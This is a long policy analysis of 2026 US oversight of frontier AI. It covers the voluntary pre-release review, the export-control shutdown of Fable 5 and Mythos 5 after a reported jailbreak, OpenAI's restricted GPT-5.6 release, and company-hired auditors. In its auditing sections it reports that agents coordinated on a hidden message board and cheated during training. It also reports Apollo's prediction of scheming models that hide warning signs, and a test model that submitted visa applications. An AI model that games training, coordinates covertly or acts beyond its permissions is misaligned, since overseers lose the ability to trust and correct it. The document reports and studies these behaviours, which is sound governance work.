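Here the government's formal access begins 58 days before the public release. Officials probably need some access before then to run the benchmark, and the order does not specify whether that time counts towards the 30 days. Thirty days is a maximum, so the developer could offer a week and still be within the order. The full 30 days would give testers far more time than the four days UK AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra.

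The model does not pass or fail at any point in this sequence. Section 3 gives officials no power to delay the model if they discover on 10 April that it can break into bank networks, and it sets no penalty if the developer decides on 1 March not to ask. The order is also written for models that go to partners before the public. If a developer went straight from government testing to public release, there would be no partner release from which to count back the 30 days.

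### The May draft

Trump had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May. The full text leaked the next day and is in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, noted that the signed order is nearly identical to the draft. The only substantive change in section 3 is the length of the government's access, which the draft set at up to 90 days. Under the draft, trusted partners in the example above would have received the model on 18 June instead of 19 April.

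Like the signed order, the leaked draft called for a "voluntary framework", and its clause ruling out a licence was word for word the same. The leaked text does not support The Next Web's account that the review was mandatory in the draft and became voluntary in the signed order.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. Trump publicly cited the American lead over China, but accounts of what changed his mind differ. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that he had spoken since the previous evening with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". Gizmodo relayed another explanation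 from Politico, that the heads of the leading AI companies could not attend and would have sent more junior executives.

Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that a review would slow them down, and that a voluntary system could become compulsory. PPC Land (2026) reported that other critics feared the 90-day wait could delay products or keep companies from sharing models with allied governments that run their own safety tests. It also reported that OpenAI supported the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that participating companies would release their models later than those that stayed out. They also doubted that the government had enough testers, since developers had recently released six models in three months. But they thought the security benefit outweighed these drawbacks, and warned that without an order the government would keep getting access through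 private arrangements with no settled rules.

Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservatives had urged the president to sign the order, and they also wanted mandatory testing. Within the administration, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among those who wanted it signed. Work on the order soon resumed. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small news site, reports that the government's files include a draft order on AI security dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled ceremony.

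Trump signed on 2 June, without a ceremony. Cutting the window to 30 days partly addressed the complaint about delay, but not Sacks's fear of compulsory review, because the wording on that point stayed the same. Trump may have signed because the length of the window had been the main problem, or because the political situation had changed more than the text.

### What officials settled in August

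The order's 60-day period ended on 1 August, and on 3 August the White House announced that the review framework was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds were classified. Although the framework itself was not classified, the White House would not disclose its contents or when companies would begin to use it.

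The next day, staff from more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, met the Office of the National Cyber Director at the White House to review the text. 高 reports that attendees were still discussing whether to meet again, so it was unclear whether the framework was final. Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were leading the work together, and the White House had not put any one department or official in charge of dealing with AI companies.

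Officials gave the details only to the companies at the meeting. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that few people had seen the framework and that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the talks. These companies may not know how to enter the review or whether they would be welcome.

Open-weight models are reportedly exempt. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes this to three unnamed people familiar with the policy. According to 高, two people with knowledge of the meeting confirmed that government advisers had told the companies they would not test open-weight models for the time being. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open-weight models made by US companies.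 Outsiders cannot check the exact terms until the White House publishes the framework. The order refers to "AI models" without distinguishing between open and closed ones, so the exemption does not come from the order.

For now, the exemption for open-weight models may change little, because they still trail closed models at hacking and a threshold based on ability already leaves out weaker models. If the gap that UK AISI estimated in July holds, an open-weight model could match a covered model's hacking skill within months. The exemption would then remove the review where it could do the most good, because a developer cannot recall published weights. One argument for the exemption is that Chinese developers publish many of the best open-weight models and are unlikely to submit them to the NSA. Reviewing only American open-weight models could therefore delay their release while equally capable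 Chinese models remained free to download.

### The dispute over secrecy

On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed the questions it had left open. At the end of October, the government formally refused to hand it over.

The refusal came in a lawsuit brought by Protect Democracy. The group had asked for the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal documents, and it sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Two weeks later it narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for both programmes. On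 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, which came to 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the office withheld them despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

One of the records is a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Bot Mutiny reports that the government withheld it under three of the act's exemptions, which protect classified information, material that another law keeps secret, and internal or legally privileged discussions. The first exemption is hard to reconcile with the August report that the framework was not classified, though part of the document may be classified, or officials may have classified it since. The exemption for internal discussions is also hard to justify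 if this is the text that officials went through with more than ten companies on 4 August.

There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. If its tasks became public, developers could train a model to do well or badly on them, and the score would no longer measure ability. Foreign governments could learn from a published threshold how much hacking skill the NSA considers dangerous, and perhaps which attacks it thinks American networks can withstand. A developer that wanted to avoid review could also keep its model just below the threshold. UK AISI keeps its test methods confidential for similar reasons. The White House has argued that the national-security tests may contain classified information, but it defends withholding unclassified material too. An official quoted by TechRadar said that being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

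Critics object mainly to the secrecy of the procedure. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, sent Trump a letter signed by more than two dozen organisations, from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute. The signatories accepted that officials might need to withhold parts of the framework, but called for its standards, requirements and structure to be public. They argued that a procedure known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules. In an earlier statement, Americans for Responsible Innovation compared the review with bank regulation, in which outside auditors know what counts as a violation. Shortly before the August meeting, five Democratic senators had asked the White House for its standards for judging models.

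Secrecy also makes a release hard to interpret. When a company releases a capable new model, outsiders cannot tell whether the model fell below the threshold, the company never asked for a review, officials found nothing alarming, or officials found something alarming and the company released it anyway. A hospital deciding how urgently to repair its systems would want to know which of these had happened. Fortune reported that the White House said on the day of the signing that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", but outsiders cannot check that claim without knowing how high the threshold is.

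The choice of trusted partners raises a different concern, because early access to a powerful model is valuable. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that choosing partners would let officials "pick winners and losers", and that organisations left out might be less prepared for new attacks. The Center for American Progress article, also by Conner, describes a hypothetical case in which officials give one political party's national committee early access before an election and refuse the other's. While the list of partners is secret, outsiders could not tell if this happened.

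The details also matter to allied governments. Conner asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It evidently does not always do so, since UK AISI tested both GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, before their public release. But the framework could still affect how early British testers get a model.

The White House could meet many of these objections without revealing the threshold. It could publish the deadlines, the criteria for choosing partners and the way to settle disagreements, and keep the test itself classified. The government told Protect Democracy in October that it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release.

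## How voluntary is the US review in practice?

The order President Trump signed in June 2026 has a clause against mandatory licensing. Ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before letting any foreigner use two of its models. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Officials took neither action under the review, because they had not yet written its procedure, but every developer now deciding whether to take part knows about both actions.

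### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 had already gone through voluntary testing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks would exist.

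Another American company then told senior officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the company was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has since joined Anthropic's staff, according to his Lawfare biography, though his article gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon operable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls as a last resort when it refused.

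Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Outsiders cannot tell who was right without seeing the demonstration.

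Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times (2026), which reprinted a Bloomberg report. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

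The department relaxed the ban in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Users regained access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They had been without it for almost three weeks.

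Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic promised in return to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Lutnick's letter lifting the controls reserved the right to bring back the licence "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The law firm Spencer Fane, which quotes that passage, notes that the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed. In September Lutnick said that he trusted Anthropic again because "they've done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026).

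### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the White House intervened. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser asked the company to limit the model's initial release to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies.

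Accounts differ on what part officials played in choosing those companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's account that it supplied names and the government gave feedback. If OpenAI would not admit a customer until officials were satisfied, that feedback amounted to approval.

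GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, stayed below "Critical", the most dangerous class on OpenAI's own scale, because it found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. GPT-6 Astra later reached that level. OpenAI said it was accepting the limits as the quickest route to a broad release, but that such a process should not become the "long-term default". It argued that the delay kept the best tools from network defenders and others.

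CAISI carried out further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that GPT-5.6 would be generally available on 9 July. A source told the news site Axios that the administration had given the "green light", but a White House official disputed the phrase, saying "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The official added that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

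Legally, that was probably accurate, since the White House had asked and no public order obliged OpenAI to agree. But OpenAI answered the request two weeks after the same administration had shut down the best models of a competitor, Anthropic. The preview delayed the general release by 13 days, a modest setback compared with Anthropic's.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Export law governs goods, software and technical information that leave the country. It also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the system, can impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. BIS had used such letters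 to block sales of advanced chips to China, but until June 2026 it had never used them to control access to an AI model.

Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown observed that the models' reported hacking ability gave officials some factual basis for that concern. But the letter covered every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for such a broad requirement on those grounds. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked in a letter of 18 June whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging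 technologies.

Rozenshtein distinguished three possibilities for what the department was controlling, and the case for a worldwide ban on users is different under each.

| What Commerce might control | Whom the control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous outputs, such as working attack code | Foreign users who obtain them | Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular outputs |
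| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside export law |

The legal case for controlling the weights is the strongest, but that control would have done little about the reported weakness and could even have kept some of Anthropic's foreign researchers from helping to fix it. To cut off ordinary users, the department needed the argument in the last row, that a person who uses a model over the internet has received an export.

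*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls that argument "a considerable stretch". A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer without seeing the weights, the design or the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that "potential access" to a technology is not a release. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had also told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it.

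The government can reasonably reply that access to a model gradually gives away part of the technology, because a rival developer can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay responds that a skilled engineer can also partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude that version. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless makes a broader case for the government, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of product with both civilian and military uses that they exist to govern. That is a good argument for controlling frontier models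 in general, but it does not show that answering a foreigner's question counts as releasing the model.

Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Anthropic's Fable 5, and on 23 June it sued the government in Washington. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to cancel the directive, saying it had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business. The company also claimed that Commerce had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

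Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the judge with nothing to cancel. Legion could answer that the department has expressly kept the power to reimpose them. It is unclear whether the case is still active. Without a ruling, the department can make the same threat again on the same doubtful authority, and a company with a model ready to sell may prefer negotiating to spending months in court.

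### The argument that the review is a licence

In late May, Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* described the draft order as about as mild as a government response could be, and voluntary cooperation as the "ceiling" of the administration's AI policy. Commerce went beyond voluntary cooperation 17 days later. The article is therefore poor support for the claim that the review is a disguised licence, although critics often pair that claim with the article's warning about improvised, case-by-case control.

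In a Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner calls the review voluntary "in name only". He concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the steps did so together. Officials now set the standard that a model must meet, influence who gets it early and affect when the public can have it. In his view, the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI's agreement two weeks later showed that the threat had worked.

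Some on the political right reached a similar view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, describes the order as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The White House had also asked Anthropic to limit an earlier Mythos model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* noted that the White House had no specific legal power to block the model and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. Officials had leverage because the company wanted to avoid making a poor relationship worse.

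The government could also use its contracts to press developers to take part, without any threat. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that the order's clause against licensing does not limit what federal agencies may ask of their suppliers. An agency could refuse to buy from a developer that had skipped the review, or give higher marks to bidders that had completed it. Tillipman compares this with FedRAMP, the federal scheme for checking the security of cloud services, which began as guidance to agencies, became a practical requirement for selling to them, and later gained a basis in statute. Requirements can also reach developers that don't supply the government directly, because a contractor that builds a government product on someone else's model may have to pass the demand on to the model's developer.

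In June, Tillipman described what agencies could do, but she did not report that any had yet made the review a condition of a contract. She also found a gap in the review's voluntary design, because the order does not stop the NSA director from deciding that a model is "covered" without a request from its developer. The developer could still refuse to hand over the model early, but it could not prevent that label or easily challenge it, and a government buyer might treat the label as a warning.

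### The case that it is still voluntary

The order sets no penalty for staying out, so an official who wanted to punish a developer for doing so would need another source of legal authority. If an official claimed that section 3 required a review, a company that had declined could cite the disclaimer in court. The disclaimer did not help Anthropic, because Lutnick relied on export law instead.

The Fable 5 episode is also weaker evidence of compulsion than Conner suggests, because Anthropic had let the government examine the model before release. By Sacks's account, the company got into trouble when it refused to fix or withdraw the model after it was already on sale. That shows what can happen to a developer that rejects officials' wishes about a release, but not that officials punish companies for refusing a test. This may be little comfort to developers, since the main reason to value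 a voluntary test is the freedom to disagree with the testers afterwards.

The government's security argument also deserves weight. If a jailbreak did unlock a model's ability to find unknown flaws and write working attacks, each day of delay would have given attackers more time to use it. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic objected to the evidence and the procedure, but said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it did so through a transparent process set out in statute.

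Officials' history with Anthropic makes their motives harder to judge. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had tried to brand the company a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute, and a court had temporarily blocked it. When the export controls came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated them as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. That is consistent with a grudge, but also with a weakness in Fable 5 that officials had not found in other models. The request to OpenAI on 25 June makes it less likely that a grudge was the whole explanation, since OpenAI had much better relations with the administration.

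### When pressure becomes unlawful

American officials may urge a company to do something they could not order it to do. The Supreme Court set out where persuasion becomes coercion in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because she opposed its views. It said she had offered one insurer leniency on unrelated violations in return. The justices unanimously allowed the NRA's free-speech claim under the First Amendment to proceed.

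Under *Vullo*, an official acts unlawfully if her conduct, taken in context, could reasonably convey an open or implied threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts look at her wording and tone, whether she has power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. She may still criticise a company, try to persuade it, and enforce valid laws against it.

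The evidence about the request to OpenAI is mixed on those points. As far as the public evidence shows, the request was polite, and nobody has described an explicit threat. The two White House offices that made it do not run the export-control system. But they belong to the same administration as the Commerce Department, which had just demonstrated its power, and Altman publicly called the limited launch "bad news". A court would want to know what officials told OpenAI in private.

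Even clear coercion would not be enough under *Vullo*, which concerns the suppression of speech. It is unsettled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech, and a demand to close a security hole has an obvious purpose other than silencing anyone. A claim would be much stronger if officials made a release depend on the political content of a model's answers. Conner fears secret demands of this kind but cites no example. Anthropic might also have a claim if it could prove that Commerce imposed the licence to punish it for its public positions.

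Outside free-speech law, a company usually defends itself by arguing that an agency has exceeded its powers, as Legion did. This argument works best against a formal order such as Lutnick's letter. A request, the mildest form of pressure, is the hardest to challenge because it gives a judge much less to strike down.

### What would settle the question

A refusal would be far more informative about whether the review is voluntary than participation by every large American developer, since companies might all join a voluntary scheme that they found useful. If a developer with a model as capable as Mythos 5 declined the review, released the model on its own schedule, kept its government contracts and heard nothing from the Commerce Department, that would be good evidence that the review was voluntary in practice. It would be even better evidence if a developer took part, rejected the officials'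 advice and suffered no reprisal, because Anthropic's trouble began with a refusal of that kind.

Comparing how officials treat similar models from different companies would also help show how voluntary the review is. If Commerce restricts every model above a certain level of danger, it is regulating a hazard, whether or not it has the legal power to do so. If it restricts only those whose makers have been uncooperative, it is using export law to enforce the review. In June, Anthropic reportedly refused a request and received an order, while OpenAI agreed to one and received no order. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, especially as officials believed they had found a specific weakness in Fable 5.

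Existing federal contracts and calls for bids would show whether agencies have started to require or reward the review. The commitments behind Lutnick's letter of 30 June would show even more. If they include a promise by Anthropic to submit its models for testing before release, the company could lose its foreign customers by declining the review, which would already make it compulsory for Anthropic.

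## What does checking by company-hired auditors add?

On 29 September 2026, six US companies promised the White House that outside auditors would check their safety controls. Government testers mostly examine models, but an auditor can also examine a company's security, its staff's use of unreleased models, and how it decides whether to release a model. Under the promise, however, each company hires its own auditor and does not have to publish the findings.

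### Testing a model and auditing a company

Auditors read access logs, incident records and board papers, and interview staff, to answer questions that testing a model leaves open. Suppose testers find that a model is excellent at hacking but that its filters block almost all misuse. They still don't know whether a thief could copy the weights, or whether the company's own engineers run the model with the filters off. If the model broke into another firm's network during an internal experiment, the testers couldn't say how soon the company would notice or whom it would tell. They also don't know whether a manager with a launch date to meet could overrule the safety team.

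Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn against judging a whole company by testing one part of it, since a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. They want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. For each risk, the auditor would check whether the company's claims are true, then compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

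Auditors can start by checking whether a company follows its own policy. Large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Researchers at GovAI, a policy research organisation, have studied how outsiders could do this kind of review, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The value of the review depends on the quality of the framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear rules on who decides. If a company promises only to take suitable precautions, an auditor will rarely be able to show that it broke that promise.

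Evaluators, auditors and certifiers do different jobs, though one organisation may do more than one. An evaluator measures something, such as how often a model helps with a cyberattack. An auditor gathers evidence, which may include an evaluator's results, and gives an opinion on whether the company's claims are accurate or its practices meet a standard. A certifier declares that a product or organisation meets a published standard, and can normally withdraw the certificate. Underwriters Laboratories, for example, certifies consumer products for manufacturers that choose to pay for it. A company that has hired an evaluator to test one model can't truthfully say that an auditor has approved its security.

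### What an auditor needs to see

Brundage and colleagues list the model's inner workings, records of its training, the company's allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. They found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user.

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced companies, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and considers the company as a whole. Only a level 4 audit could rule out serious deception by the company, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that do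 this kind of assessment, so they stand to benefit from more of it. Still, the levels make it harder for a company to present a limited check as a thorough one.

An investigation in the summer of 2026 showed both the value of access and how a company can limit it. Three researchers from METR spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face incident. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), they used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct a message board on which the agents had communicated. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how the company could address it. On the day METR published its findings, OpenAI reported that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had then reinforced it. METR's researchers could describe in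 detail what the agents did, but the public has only OpenAI's account of the cause.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants outsiders to examine the training process. Its researchers expect some models to show signs of scheming, or covertly pursuing their own aims, partway through training, then hide or lose those signs before the final version, which is the one testers normally receive. They propose giving assessors access to intermediate versions, training data and records, and the developer's decisions about any warning signs. This work could happen during training, so it need not delay a release. Apollo's claim about scheming is a prediction, and it hopes to do these assessments itself, but the OpenAI case shows that training records can contain evidence that a test of the finished model would miss.

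Developers worry that deep access will expose their weights and trade secrets, and evaluators worry that a developer that sees their questions will train its next model on them. In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage runs, and Google reported a test designed to protect both sides. They ran a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, inside a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read. After both sides approved the code that would run there, the weights and AVERI's questions entered in encrypted form, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

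The protection was incomplete because AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped to verify that the enclave was genuine. AVERI therefore still had to trust the company it was checking. The computing overhead was estimated at under 5%, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. The method could make it easier to test closed models for hacking ability, where both the questions and the weights are sensitive. Auditors would still need documents and interviews to find out whether executives ignored a warning.

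### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, is two pages long, including a page of signatures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it sets out four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
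2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The fourth layer could matter most inside a company. If the external auditor reports to independent directors, an executive who wants to launch a model can't easily suppress a bad finding. The third layer is less strict than it appears, because the accord allows an "auditor or evaluator" and doesn't specify a level of assurance. One company could commission a long investigation of its security and decision-making while another commissioned a narrow check of its filters, and both could say they had met the commitment.

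The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, although the White House's December statement lists SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, instead of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the 2023 promises, are missing, as are the Chinese developers of many leading open-weight models. Microsoft's absence is weak evidence that it opposes outside checks, because its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for independent assessment by qualified third parties and mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

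The accord has no penalty for a company that breaks its promises, names no enforcer and does not require anyone to publish an audit. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was "a start". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense.

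In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the free-market Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but said it left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Both views are compatible with the accord's text, which describes a reasonable system of checks but leaves the quality of those checks to the companies.

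### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission head Andrew Ferguson, defence undersecretary Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor.

The force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross would run a working group on the accord, while Michael would build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders told companies they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. Their first case was an Anthropic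 test model that had submitted visa applications. The first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, so it is unclear what the force itself could do to a company that ignored its leaders' warning.

On 3 December the force and the six companies agreed the accord's first deadlines, which the White House published that evening. Stan (2026) sets them out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

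| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether it is keeping its promises |

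These dates make the promises easier to check, because by New Year each company will either have hired an auditor or not. But the audits themselves have no completion date. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, also notes that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the companies are to monitor, and that there is no deadline for putting the safeguards fully into practice.

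The dates are also in an awkward order, because companies are to hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards in place. An auditor can use that month to study the company and comment on draft standards, but cannot yet say whether the company meets them. The board committee could also hold its first review on the day the standards are due, when it would have little evidence of whether anyone was following them. Auditors will therefore be unable to report much about compliance until later in 2027.

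### When the audited company chooses and pays

An auditor who depends on a client for income has a reason to avoid upsetting it. The client can exploit this without asking for a false report, by hiring the firm with the gentlest reputation, agreeing only to a narrow scope, or declining to renew the contract after a harsh finding. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Frontier AI also has very few large clients. The accord has six signatories, so an auditing firm that loses one of them loses a sixth of that market.

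The best experimental evidence on this conflict comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the authorities required certain plants to commission environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians repeated the auditors' readings at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the assigned auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

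Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

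The experiment shows that an audit system can go badly wrong while appearing to work, and that the same kind of auditor can report far more honestly under different incentives. The researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment. The repeat measurements, in which a second technician measured the same chimney, may have been essential. They are also the hardest element to copy in AI, because two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether a company's safety team has enough authority. That room for judgement makes a biased audit harder to detect, so the problem could be worse in AI than it was in Gujarat. But auditors may risk their reputations more in a handful of closely watched AI audits than they did in routine factory visits.

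### Ways to make auditors more independent

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a system much like the one in Gujarat. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to companies. Companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the audits, and the program would also help new auditing firms enter the market. The proposal would require Congress to act. Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors to do the work because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to make federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan pressure.

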